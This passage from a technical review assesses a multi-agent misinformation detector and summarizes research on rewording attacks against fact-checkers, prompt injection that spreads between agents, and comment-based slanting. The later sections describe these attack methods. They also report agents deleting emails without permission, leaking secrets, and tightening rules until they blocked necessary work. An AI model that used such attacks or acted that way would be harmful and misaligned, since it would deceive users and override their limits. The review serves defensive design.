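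With OpenAI's embedding model, the main one in the study, the detector caught between 95.2% and 99.3% of the false items. It made more errors on true items, wrongly flagging 255 of the 2,000 true paragraphs in French. With either of the other two embedding models, it wrongly flagged more than 420 of the 2,000 true articles. False alarms matter more on ordinary pages, where most text is true.

These figures are slightly optimistic because Aldahoul and Zaki tried two versions of the verifier's instructions on each task and reported the better score. Both versions first tell the verifier to check whether the text "discusses the same topic" as the false headline, though they then tell it to consider meaning and intent. A correction discusses the same topic as the rumour it corrects, so this wording could lead the verifier to flag the water authority's denial in the Eastmere article.

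### Falsehoods that aren't in the database

Every false test item came from a headline in the database, and the sample article about Australia opens by quoting the stored headline word for word. The experiment therefore shows that the detector can find known falsehoods in a new form, but it doesn't show whether the detector can catch new ones. Aldahoul and Zaki could have tested this with the 15,950 false headlines they collected but left out of the database.

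The results for true items allow a rough guess. Like a true statement, a new falsehood has no match in the database, and the detector let through about nine in ten true items. If the database covers a share c of the falsehoods that users encounter, the detector catches about

c × s + (1 − c) × f

of them, where s is the share of known falsehoods that it catches and f is the share of unmatched texts that it flags by mistake. For French paragraphs with OpenAI's embeddings, s is 0.977 and f is 0.1275. The detector would then catch about 55% of falsehoods if the database covered half of them, and about 30% if it covered a fifth. Some of these catches would be luck, because the detector would have matched the text to the wrong headline. The true rate could be higher, since many new rumours recycle old ones.

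### What the experiment leaves open

Llama alone and Llama with the database had different tasks, so the contrast between their results is less dramatic than it looks. Llama alone had to refuse a request, although accurately translating a false article is arguably correct behavior. Llama with the database, acting as a detector, was given the matching headline and had to answer yes or no.

In a fairer comparison, Llama answered a direct question about the plain headlines, both with and without the database. Alone, it caught 53.26% of the false headlines and accepted 68.6% of the true ones. With the database, these figures rose to 99.76% and 85.25%. The database clearly helps, although here too it contained every false headline in the test.

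In the summarization test, the detector received the long article with a request to summarize it, and in the translation test it received the foreign-language paragraph. Although the task names may suggest otherwise, it never had to judge a summary or an English translation made by another agent, so the results don't show how much worse a verifier does when an earlier agent shortens or translates the text.

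The researchers also gave each text to the detector whole, without passing it through a working handoff. The plugin's crawler would cut a 500-word article into chunks. The first chunk of the article about Australia would contain the false headline. Later chunks would contain general remarks about privacy and data theft, which might match nothing in the database or match an unrelated headline.

### Edits that make a known claim harder to find

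Fact-checkers use a similar method, called claim matching, to find out whether someone has already checked a claim. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, tested how well it works after the kinds of edits people make when they share claims online. They had GPT-4o change the capitalization, add typos, negate the claim, swap names, rewrite it freely or put it into another dialect of English. They measured how highly 12 search methods, most of them embedding models, ranked the right fact-check. The score is 1 if the right fact-check always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

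Free rewriting by a language model did little harm when the system searched short fact-check statements, and it often improved the results. This agrees with the plugin's good results on rewritten headlines. But when the system searched full fact-check articles, one model's score fell by up to 9 points out of 100. Other edits lowered scores more consistently. The score of a small, widely used embedding model fell from 0.76 to 0.68 with typos, from 0.76 to 0.66 with swapped names and from 0.74 to 0.65 in Nigerian Pidgin. A much larger model, NV-Embed-v2, lost no more than 0.03 on the same edits. Aldahoul and Zaki tested none of these edits, which are common in the comment threads and social media posts their plugin is meant to read.

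Both models did far worse on 721 longer claims from a different source and period. The small model scored 0.53 and the large one 0.64, even though a matching fact-check existed for each claim. The plugin passes only the top headline to Llama, so a match in second place counts as a miss. When Magomere and colleagues counted only matches ranked first, the scores fell to 0.43 and 0.55.

In claim matching, a fact-checker wants a negated claim such as "the reservoir is not poisoned" to bring up the fact-check about the poisoning rumour, because the same evidence settles both. Magomere and colleagues therefore count this as a correct match. In the plugin, the two should not match, because the match can lead the verifier to flag the denial. A better embedding model won't prevent that.

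### Rewording attacks on systems that search for evidence

A fact-checker that searches the web can judge claims that no one has checked before. But its searches depend on how the claim is worded, so an attacker who rewords the claim can change which evidence it finds without altering any source.

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) attacked four such systems with 500 political claims from PolitiFact. One language model reworded each claim, and a second used the failed attempts to revise the first one's instructions. The attacker had ten attempts and saw only whether the system called the claim true or false. The attack success rate in the table below is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong. The last column gives the rate after a language model had simplified the reworded claims.

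| System | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success rate | After simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar, a commercial search model | 86.20% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| Verifact, a research system | 82.40% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ICL, a research system | 71.20% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| ClaimBuster's fact matcher, an older tool | 61.00% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

ClaimBuster's figure exaggerates the danger because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as an error, and ClaimBuster often gave that answer. It does less harm than calling a false claim true, provided that the manager reports it to the user.

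The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read. They also contained more hedging words, such as "reportedly" and "might". Older attacks that swap letters or single words succeeded against Perplexity at most 1.16% of the time, although they had less information because they ran against a stand-in model.

An attacker doesn't need access to the system under attack. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed rewrites of claims against one search-enabled OpenAI model, then tested them on three other fact-checking systems. The rewrites made claims harder to search for, complicated the sentences, or replaced plain statements with indirect ones that take several steps to resolve. The accuracy of the strongest system, DEFAME, fell from 78.7% to 53.7%, which is barely better than guessing because about half the test claims were true. Accuracy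 on the other two systems fell from 77.5% to 61.9% and from 66.1% to 51.1%.

Persuasive language has a similar effect. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) rewrote claims with 15 techniques common in propaganda, such as slogans and appeals to popularity. They gave the verifier the correct evidence, so any errors came from its judgement, not from the search. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained to check claims from Wikipedia. Two larger models gave similar results.

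| Version of the claim | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% |
| Translated into German and back | 92.2% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% |
| Persuasive rewrite, technique chosen at random | 76.4% |
| Most damaging persuasive rewrite of each claim | 16.4% |

The last row is a worst case, in which the attacker can try every technique and see how the verifier responds. With a randomly chosen technique, most of the errors were, unexpectedly, rejections of true claims. The verifier rejected 39% of the true claims it had previously accepted, and accepted 7% of the false claims it had previously rejected. Emotional or slanted wording may therefore cause more false alarms than missed falsehoods.

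Leite and colleagues found that vagueness was the most harmful technique overall. Replacing "50 days" with "approximately one and a half months" makes a claim harder to refute and makes evidence about it harder to find. Across two sets of claims, vague wording cut the share of the right evidence in the first five results by 54 percentage points with keyword search and 44 with embeddings. A careless summary can remove numbers and names in the same way, so similar losses could occur without an attacker.

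The language models in these three studies are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Perplexity's resistance suggests that newer systems handle rewording better, but no model can use evidence that the search failed to find.

### When a rewrite no longer makes the false claim

Attack success rates can be badly inflated because most studies would count a changed verdict as a successful attack even when the rewrite corrected or weakened the false claim, and the verifier was right to change its verdict. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* came out in 2010. One rewrite replaced 2010 with the correct year, 2007, and the usual measure counted it as a success.

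Cen and colleagues propose a second measure that requires the rewrite to preserve the falsehood. For N false claims that the verifier first judged correctly, the two rates are

ordinary rate = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

valid rate = (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_Np_N) / N

Here fᵢ is 1 if the rewrite of claim i changes the verdict and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is 1 only if the rewrite still makes the original false claim. To determine pᵢ, their software breaks the claim into simple statements and checks whether each one, including its dates and quantities, still follows from the rewrite. Its results matched human judgements on 87.5% of 400 pairs.

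In the most extreme case, rewrites that dropped details changed the verdict on 294 of 375 claims (78.4%), but only one of the 294 still made the original claim. No method achieved a valid rate above 8.8% against the stronger of the two verifiers, which was based on Gemma 7B. Weaker systems are still vulnerable, however. GPT-4.1's more complex rewrites achieved a valid rate of 51.66% against a verifier based on BERT, a much older model.

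This criticism applies less to the studies by Bethany and colleagues and by Ou and colleagues, which both checked whether the meaning had survived. Bethany and colleagues accepted only rewrites that passed two similarity tests and a check by a language model, and Ou and colleagues had people review borderline cases. It is still unclear, though, whether a rewrite that adds a hedge keeps the original meaning. "Chemicals have reportedly poisoned the reservoir" can be true even if the reservoir is clean, because someone did report it, but many readers will take it as the same rumour.

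### Translation in ordinary use

The small loss from translating into German and back suggests that good machine translation between well-resourced languages does limited harm. The plugin's results on translated paragraphs are also encouraging, but those paragraphs were machine-translated from English and lacked the slang, local names and idioms of a rumour that began in Hindi or Arabic.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. Flawed evidence reduced accuracy more in languages for which models have less training data. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. A crawler that translates pages in these languages is therefore likely to help the verifier on average but still cause errors on some pages.

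### Simplifying the text and keeping the original

Several proposed remedies reverse the rewording before the search begins. Bethany and colleagues found that simplification cut attack success rates by 40% to 65%. They tested it only on rewrites that had already worked, so the attacker had no chance to adapt, and the test doesn't show how simplification affects ordinary claims.

Magomere and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite claims in a standard form before searching for a match. For claims with swapped names, this raised the small embedding model's score from 0.66 to 0.75, almost the same as for unedited claims. Combined with extra training of the embedding model, the rewriting raised the score on the 721 longer claims from 0.53 to 0.62. Ou and colleagues suggest training verifiers on pairs of original and reworded claims, and checking search queries before using them, but they tested neither.

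Simplification can also create errors. The simplifier that Bethany and colleagues used removes ambiguous qualifiers, which helps when an attacker has added them. But honest reporting may need its qualifiers to be accurate. If a journalist writes that chemicals "may have" reached the reservoir, a simplifier that removes "may have" could make the sentence false.

For this reason, the original text should accompany every translated, shortened or simplified version. The invented examples below show what can happen to the water authority's denial on the Eastmere page. The original gives the denial, the two clean tests and the reservoir's position upstream of the factory.

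| Version sent to the manager | What the verifier can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| "The water authority has responded to claims that the fire polluted the reservoir." | That the authority denied the claims, and why |
| "Chemicals did not reach the reservoir. Two tests found nothing." | Who says so and who did the tests |
| "Officials say that recent checks raised no major concerns." | What they tested, and that they found nothing at all |

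Comparing embeddings won't reliably catch such changes. When Cen and colleagues discarded rewrites whose embeddings differed too much from the original's, one attack's success rate fell only from 41.07% to 40.27%, although its valid rate was 2.13%. Their statement-by-statement check is a better model for a handoff, but a builder would need to run it in both directions because it detects only missing statements, not added ones. The one-way check would miss the details that GPT-4o mini invented about the microchips.

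The crawler can send the manager both the original text and the altered version, and record which model made the change, under what instructions and from which language. The verifier can search with both versions, which helps when one wording finds evidence that the other misses, and base its verdict on the original. If the two versions lead to different verdicts, the manager can ask a person to review the claim or report it as unresolved. Using both versions roughly doubles the amount of searching and judging.

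Keeping the original text protects against a bad translation or summary inside the pipeline. It offers less protection when a website publishes a claim that is already disguised, because the original is then the disguised text. In that case, searching with the simplified version may turn up the evidence, and comparing it with the original may show whether the simplifier changed the claim too much. None of these studies measured how often the two versions would conflict on ordinary pages, so a builder would have to find out how many cases people would need to review.

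## Routing and summarizing by the manager

The manager agent decides where to send each chunk it receives. In many systems it also writes the next agent a brief that summarizes the material and sets the question. Both tasks can fail without an attacker. If the manager misroutes a chunk, the verifier searches the wrong evidence, and if it writes the brief carelessly, the verifier judges an altered claim.

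The manager in Aldahoul and Zaki's plugin forwards each chunk unchanged, so their results cover routing but not summarizing. Most of the evidence on summarizing comes from office work, banking and medicine, though one study tested summaries of health videos made before a misinformation check.

### Routing by topic

The plugin's optional topic agent, which runs on GPT-4o mini, assigns exactly one category to each false headline in the database but assigns an incoming text every category that seems to fit. A search limited to the text's categories will miss a matching headline if the headline's category isn't among them.

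Aldahoul and Zaki measured how often this happened for each kind of disguised falsehood. The detection rates in the table below are for OpenAI's embedding model. The last column is an estimate from their figures, because they report no detection results with the topic agent on.

| Text | Right category included | Median search speed-up | Detection without routing | Estimated detection with routing |
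|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | 78.27% | 3.56× | 97.38% | 76.2% |
| 500-word article | 91.18% | 2.18× | 99.30% | 90.5% |
| French paragraph | 90.32% | 2.5× | 97.72% | 88.3% |
| Arabic paragraph | 89.82% | 2.5× | 97.26% | 87.4% |
| Hindi paragraph | 89.58% | 2.5× | 95.20% | 85.3% |
| Chinese paragraph | 89.30% | 2.5× | 96.44% | 86.1% |
| Spanish paragraph | 90.36% | 2.5× | 97.90% | 88.5% |

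Aldahoul and Zaki suggest that multiple-choice questions did worst because their answers often come from different subjects. The question about Australia microchipping its citizens, for instance, also mentions population density and healthcare.

The estimate assumes that the verifier misses every misrouted item, and that routing errors and detection errors are independent. The detection rate is then the product of the two success rates. For multiple-choice questions, that is

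0.7827 × 0.9738 ≈ 0.762

Out of 5,000 false items, the detector would miss about 1,190 instead of 131.

The independence assumption has little effect on the detection estimate. If the topic agent also misrouted every item that the verifier misses anyway, detection would be 78.3%, and if it misrouted none of them, 75.7%. Some misrouted items might still be caught, because they could resemble another headline closely enough for Llama to flag them. If that happened as often as it does with true questions, about 10% of the time, detection would be about 78%. Routing could also reduce false alarms, because a narrower search leaves fewer headlines for a true text to resemble, but nobody has tested this.

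The judge agent wouldn't notice a wrong route, because the verifier's and the manager's outputs would still agree.

### When to search every category

The speed-up applies to the database search, which is a small job with only 5,000 headlines. Calling GPT-4o mini for the categories and computing the embeddings also take time. The two commercial embedding services that Aldahoul and Zaki used accept two requests a second. At that rate, the 32 labelled chunks of the Eastmere page would take 16 seconds if the plugin sent them one at a time, however fast the search was.

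A more cautious design would search the chosen categories first, then the rest if nothing matched. This would find the headlines that are missed when a chunk is routed to the wrong categories, and it would never need more comparisons than one full search. But most text on ordinary pages matches no known falsehood, so most chunks would go through both searches. If 5% of chunks found a match in the first search, and that search was 2.5 times as fast as a full one, this design would reduce the average search time by only 3%.

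A detector with a few thousand headlines should therefore search all categories every time. Aldahoul and Zaki point out that routing by topic makes more sense for a much larger database. In that case, a builder could reduce the misses by giving each stored headline several categories instead of one. The Eastmere rumour, for example, belongs under health, the environment and public safety, and a model might file it under "Conspiracy Theories (General)" because of the talk of a cover-up.

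### How a brief turns a rumour into an assertion

The Eastmere article opens by reporting that chemicals from the fire have poisoned the reservoir "according to posts that residents have shared thousands of times". A manager with a limit of 20 words might write this brief for the verifier:

> Chemicals from Monday's paint factory fire poisoned Eastmere's reservoir, and shops sold out of bottled water by noon on Wednesday.

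The brief keeps the cause, the place and both days, but drops the source of the claim and the water authority's denial. The newspaper now appears to assert a rumour that it only reported. If the rumour is in the database, the verifier will probably flag the article, even though the article corrects it. If the rumour isn't in the database, the manager may tell the user that the poisoning is verified.

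The word limit isn't entirely to blame. A brief of 16 words can keep what matters:

> Residents' posts say chemicals poisoned the reservoir. The water authority denies it after two clean tests.

### Summaries before a misinformation check

Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) ran the test closest to this situation in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*. They used 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health, 64 labelled fake and 10 labelled real by one of the researchers. The same language model judged each video from its title, description and one of four versions of its transcript.

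| Version of the transcript | Fake videos missed, out of 64 | Real videos flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 6 |
| Health-related sentences in their original wording | 9 | 4 |
| Passages found by a search | 14 | 3 |
| Summary by a language model | 32 | 2 |

When given summaries, the model missed half of the fake videos. The summaries contained less emotional language, fewer conversational signs of doubt, such as "maybe" and "I wonder", and a larger share of institutional and technical terms. Wake and colleagues suggest that this made fake videos look more coherent and authoritative, although they didn't test whether these changes caused the errors.

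With the full transcript, the model called 69 of the 74 videos fake and classified 67 of the 74 correctly. Calling every video fake would have got 64 right, which makes the full transcript's lead less impressive. The experiment clearly shows that shortening the text made the model less likely to call a video fake, but ten real videos are too few to measure how much worse it became at telling fake from real. A small 2024 model wrote the summaries, so a current model might do better.

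### Qualifiers disappear before facts

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a message survive a handoff. They wrote 36 short office scenarios that combined a fact the next agent needed with phrases limiting how that agent could use the information. Language models then summarized each scenario for the next agent. The table shows survival scores for summaries of at most 25 words, where 1 means everything survived intact and 0 means everything disappeared.

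| Content | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts needed for the task | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Limits on who may be told | 0.806 | 0.815 |
| Bans on disclosing something | 0.865 | 0.675 |
| Hedges, such as "not confirmed" | 0.482 | 0.375 |
| Private sources, such as "Alex told me this privately" | 0.285 | 0.075 |

Hedges and sources, which distinguish a reported rumour from an assertion, did worst. Most of the loss came from tight word limits. Across all the phrases that limit a claim, GPT-5-mini scored 0.954 in ordinary handoffs, 0.919 with a 40-word limit and 0.690 with a 25-word limit.

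The study is about privacy, however, so the harm it considers is an agent revealing a secret rather than misjudging a claim. It also included only 14 hedges and 10 private sources, and each scenario had about one fact to keep, which partly explains why the facts survived so well. Summaries of texts full of facts can lose details too, and *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact numbers and exceptions are lost first. This could affect the two clean tests on the Eastmere page.

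Medical notes are closer to news reports, because their hedges show how strong the evidence is. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three language models summarize clinical documents for the next clinician. About half of the findings made it into the summaries. Of those, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, and 38% to 42% became definite statements, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". Over a third of the qualifiers were denials such as "no evidence of", and losing one can reverse the meaning. The percentages are approximate because software labelled the qualifiers, and reviewers found about 82% of the labels they checked correct.

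### Losses in longer jobs

A manager that works through many pages in one session can also lose the user's instructions. When a conversation approaches the limit of what a model can read, the software often replaces the history with a summary, a step known as compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, placed user instructions in long chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks, and found that on average only 17% survived compaction. In a separate experiment, a user told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act yet. The agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it.

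A fact-checking manager could lose a standing instruction, such as "don't flag articles that correct a rumour", in the same way. But the 17% figure is too pessimistic for a single news article. Most of the test sessions were about 100,000 tokens long, roughly 40 times the length of the median article in Foley's benchmark. In the tool-use sessions, survival reached about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens. Starting a new session for each page and repeating the instructions each time would avoid most of this loss.

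Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, studied checks on bank customers, where agents must pass on facts that determine whether a case needs escalating. They counted how many of the facts found by one agent were lost before reaching the agent that needed them.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Fixed chain of three agents | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
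| Manager with specialized agents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single-agent figures are zero because a single agent has no handoffs. The other figures come from few cases. The check looked for set terms in each message, so it may have counted some paraphrases as losses. The agents completed only 8 of 596 cases correctly, which makes it hard to tell how much the lost facts mattered.

The most useful result for fact-checking is that losing details caused errors in both directions. When agents lost a warning sign, they failed to escalate a risky case. In another task, a customer had the same name as a public official but a different birth date and nationality. When agents lost those differences, they escalated a harmless case. A brief that omits the water authority's denial would similarly cause a false alarm.

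In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that better models do not solve the problem, despite GPT-4.1 mini's low losses. They gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions, for example by asking the agents to prepare payments but not issue them. Averaged over eight arrangements of agents, teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models in mid-2026, lost or weakened the user's limit in 44.7% of tasks, compared with 1.2% for teams running on the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Sol rarely took a reserved action itself, but when it managed teams of Nano agents, those teams did so in about a quarter of tasks.

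More than 70% of the losses in teams with managers happened at the first handoff, even when the team had three levels of managers. A builder should therefore check the manager's first brief before later ones.

In these office and banking studies, the researchers knew in advance which phrase had to survive, usually an instruction or a rule. In fact-checking, a news article doesn't mark its crucial sentence, and the manager may not be able to identify it until the verifier has looked for evidence. The loss rates therefore don't apply to a misinformation detector, but the general pattern probably does, since Du and colleagues found it in medical notes and Wake and colleagues found a related change in videos.

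### Passing on the original text

As with translated and simplified text, the safest remedy is to give the verifier the original. The brief then needs only the question and instructions. It can also list the numbers of the chunks that the verifier should read in the crawler's saved copy.

*MasDrift* offers indirect evidence that a verifier is safer returning to the source than relying on each agent to pass qualifiers on correctly. Xu and colleagues compared two ways to enforce the user's limits. In one, a separate agent derived rules from the user's original request, and software checked every action against them. This reduced forbidden actions with every model and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. In the other, agents passed the rules along from one to the next. This stopped the forbidden actions, but the agents tightened the rules at each handoff until they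 blocked necessary work, which lowered completion by up to 36.3 points.

### Verbatim quotes

When the material is too long to pass on whole, the manager can quote from it instead of summarizing it. Software can then check that each quote appears word for word in the source. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this check for the user requirements that its agents pass on in signed lists.

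An exact quote can still mislead the verifier if it leaves out the attribution. Suppose the manager quotes "Chemicals from Monday's paint factory fire have poisoned Eastmere's reservoir" from an article, but the original sentence goes on to attribute that claim to a source. To avoid this, the manager should quote whole sentences, along with any denial elsewhere on the page.

Finding the relevant sentences is the harder part. In Wake and colleagues' experiment, the method that kept original sentences missed 9 videos, while the one that used summaries missed 32. But when the researchers checked eight of the videos by hand, the first method had picked out only 22.7% of the relevant sentences.

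### A separate record of qualifiers

The manager can also keep the qualifiers apart from the summary, where a word limit can't squeeze them out. For the Eastmere page, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Chemicals from the fire poisoned the reservoir |
| Who makes it | Residents, in social media posts |
| What the article does with it | Reports it without endorsing it |
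| Who disputes it, and why | The water authority, which tested twice and found nothing, and says the reservoir is upstream |
| Where to check | Article, parts 1 and 2 |

The best evidence for this approach comes from *Lost in Context Compaction*. A small language model copied user instructions into a separate list, which the software attached to each summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions. But the model's task was easier than a fact-checker's because it only had to find instructions in the user's messages. A fact-checker has to find qualifiers, which can appear anywhere in an article and take many forms.

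Elaborate forms don't necessarily preserve limiting phrases better than free text. In *Facts Without Rules*, a detailed form with separate fields preserved fewer of them with two of the three models, while a simple template with headings did at least as well as free text with all three. Specific wording also mattered. When a message contained a secret and the phrase "use discretion", GPT-5-mini revealed the secret in 35 of 48 cases, and in 6 of 48 when the message asked it to consider not disclosing that particular fact. By analogy, "the water authority denies this" should help a verifier more than "disputed", though nobody has tested it.

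A wrong entry in the record can undo the benefit. GPT-5-mini revealed secrets in none of 48 cases when each fact carried the correct permissions, but in 44 when the permissions were reversed. If the record wrongly lists an article as endorsing the rumour, a verifier that relies on the record will make the same mistake as one that reads a bad summary. The record should therefore link to the original sentences, and the verifier should rely on those if the two conflict.

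### Instructions and checks for summaries

If a system has to use summaries, the easiest improvement is to add an instruction to preserve uncertainty. In Du and colleagues' experiment, a prompt that included this instruction raised the share of findings stated with the right level of certainty from 43–46% to 56–63%. About a quarter still became definite statements.

A separate check could catch some of the rest. When Du and colleagues showed one of the models a finding and asked how certain the finding was, the model chose the right level out of five 78% of the time. It could often recognize a hedge that it would have dropped while summarizing. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) provides suitable questions for this check, such as whether a summary omits hedges, changes who made a claim or presents speculation as fact. The checking agent needs the original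 text to answer them, so the system may as well give that text to the verifier too.

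## Planted instructions and slanted comments that pass from agent to agent

The comments under the Eastmere article can sway the verdict in two ways. One commenter might plant an instruction for AI systems, and if the first agent obeys and repeats it, the next agent may obey it too. Other commenters might post angry remarks about the water authority. An agent that reads them may give the authority's denial less weight and pass that lower opinion on, even though the remarks contain no instruction.

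A filter can search for planted instructions, and software can block the actions they specify. Neither measure does much about slanted comments, since many are ordinary opinions and the rest look like them.

### Instructions that copy themselves

Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that a planted instruction can spread through a group of agents like a computer virus. The instruction tells an agent to do something harmful and to copy the instruction into its output, which the next agent reads.

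A planted instruction can pass from agent to agent without being obeyed if the agents forward the text unchanged. The manager in Aldahoul and Zaki's plugin forwards each chunk this way, so a planted comment reaches the verifier. The comment is unlikely to go further, because the verifier's reply format allows only an identifier and a status. If the manager writes a brief instead, the instruction reaches the verifier only if the manager quotes or obeys it.

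Later experiments suggest that copied instructions often fade. *AgentWorm* (2026) followed infections through as many as five handoffs. When agents passed an instruction on purely as text, it became vaguer and lost authority, for example by changing from a "Coordinator directive" to a "Peer suggestion". But when an agent wrote an instruction into the file of standing orders that it reads at startup, the instruction was still there after five restarts, and no agent ever removed it. A detector that stores notes from earlier pages therefore needs to check what it saves as well as what its agents send each other.

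*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a small test in which attackers tried to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret. One agent revealed it, but the other two didn't repeat it. In another setup, where one agent coordinated several others, an attack failed in all five trials when the researchers sent it once, but worked in three of five when they sent it up to 15 times. An attacker could repeat an attack that often on a page with thirty comments, though the experiment didn't test this.

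Planted instructions also tend to succeed more often when they arrive early. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked at office and banking tasks that took an undefended agent four steps. Attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the planted instruction arrived in the first step, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and never in the fourth. They attribute this to the agent keeping everything it has read and rereading the instruction before each later decision. In a misinformation detector, the web page arrives at the first step, where these attacks succeeded most often.

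### Injection through messages between agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how often planted instructions work in a system of six agents that analyses financial filings. They tested 50 versions of each of 14 types of attack. An attack counted as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. The table shows the results when only written instructions protected the agents, and when the system had four additional defences.

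| Where the instruction enters | Types of attack | Success with written instructions only | Success with all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Documents and tool results | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The coordinating agent's decisions | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

The 31% success rate for messages between agents is an average across four attacks. The most successful, in which a compromised agent put instructions in its output, worked 36% of the time. Messages that imitated the format of system instructions worked 34% of the time. Long messages that pushed the receiver's own instructions out of view worked 28% of the time, and requests that sent work to the wrong agents worked 26% of the time.

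These rates are close to a worst case for older models. Paul and Nandy ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, reported the highest of the three rates, and reworked attacks that failed in early rounds. The attacks aimed to trigger forbidden actions, such as leaking data or skipping a compliance check, so the 31% rate does not measure how often a misinformation detector would give a wrong verdict. The 48% success rate for instructions hidden in documents is at least as relevant to a planted comment, because the comment enters the pipeline as part of a document.

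The four defences are signed messages, a check on all text entering or leaving an agent, tool permissions limited to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual traffic. The text check cut attacks through documents and tools from 43% to 9.5% but left attacks through messages at 31%. Signing cut message attacks to 2.8% but left document attacks at 43%. Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but the figures for the four categories average 3.2%. They used a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who studied the defences might do better.

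### Comments that slant a verdict

Some detectors use reader comments as clues to whether a story is true, so anyone who can post a comment has some influence over the verdict. *MALCOM* (2020) introduced the first attack to exploit this in neural-network detectors. Its generated comments made detectors label news as real 90% of the time on average. Wei and colleagues describe later attacks that used genuine comments, selected to mislead, instead of writing new ones.

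In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested language models on real and fake news accompanied by machine-written comments that distorted facts, confused the logic or stirred up emotion. On one set of Chinese social media posts, the F1 score of Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, fell from 0.831 to 0.282, worse than random guessing. On a small English set, it fell from 0.553 to 0.343. When the researchers tested their own detector, emotional comments changed the most verdicts and factual distortions the fewest.

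Training on malicious comments brought Qwen's score on the first set back up to 0.716 and raised the score of the researchers' detector from 0.792 to 0.945. However, the training and test comments came from the same three language models, so these gains may not carry over to comments from other sources.

### Ten comments in a chain of three agents

Tong and colleagues tested single models. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) examined what happens when a model that has read slanted comments passes its opinion to another model.

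The experiment used 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall elected officials, 31 legislators and one mayor. In each case, three agents judged in turn whether voters should remove the official. All three received the same official evidence, Wikipedia background and posts from the official's Facebook page. Each agent passed its stance, confidence level and written reason to the next. Six chains combined GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in every possible order, and three more each used one model throughout. The models' training data ended before the votes, so they couldn't have memorized the results.

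The researchers then showed the first agent ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall. They ran the same chains without the comments and calculated the shift for each position in the chain:

shift = average of (stance with comments − stance without comments)

The stance scale runs from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly for it). The agents chose from seven points on this scale, so one step is about 0.33. The table also shows the results for a second set of comments, most of which opposed recall.

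| Agent | Shift after pro-recall comments | Shift after anti-recall comments |
|---|---|---|
| First, which read the comments | +0.171 | −0.066 |
| Second | +0.105 | −0.058 |
| Third | +0.078 | −0.047 |

The pro-recall comments moved the first agent by about half a step, and a little under half of that shift remained by the third agent. When all three agents could read the comments, the shift in the second and third agents was 0.032 larger on average.

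The size of the shift depended heavily on the first agent's model. The pro-recall comments moved Claude by 0.28, enough to turn an average stance slightly against recall into one slightly in favour. They moved GPT-4.1 by 0.17 and Gemini by 0.07, though Gemini's shift could be chance. The order of the models had no detectable effect on how much of the shift survived.

Fifty comments moved the first agent less than ten did, and a hundred made no detectable difference. Tone mattered more than number. The ten most extreme comments moved the agent by 0.205, compared with 0.104 for ten mild ones, which fits Tong and colleagues' finding that emotional comments do the most damage. An attacker may therefore need only a few heated comments, so limiting how many comments the verifier reads would offer little protection.

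### What the next agent takes over

Hsu and colleagues repeated the pro-recall experiment but changed what each agent passed on. This time they measured drift, the distance between an agent's stance and the stance the same model took when it saw only the official evidence. The figures are averages for the second and third agents.

| What the agent passes on | Drift |
|---|---|
| Stance, confidence and written reason | +0.097 |
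| Written reason only | +0.067 |
| Stance and confidence only | +0.021 |

Withholding the written reason removed almost four-fifths of the drift. The reason could carry the bias through its arguments, its wording or a plain statement of opinion, and the experiment doesn't separate these.

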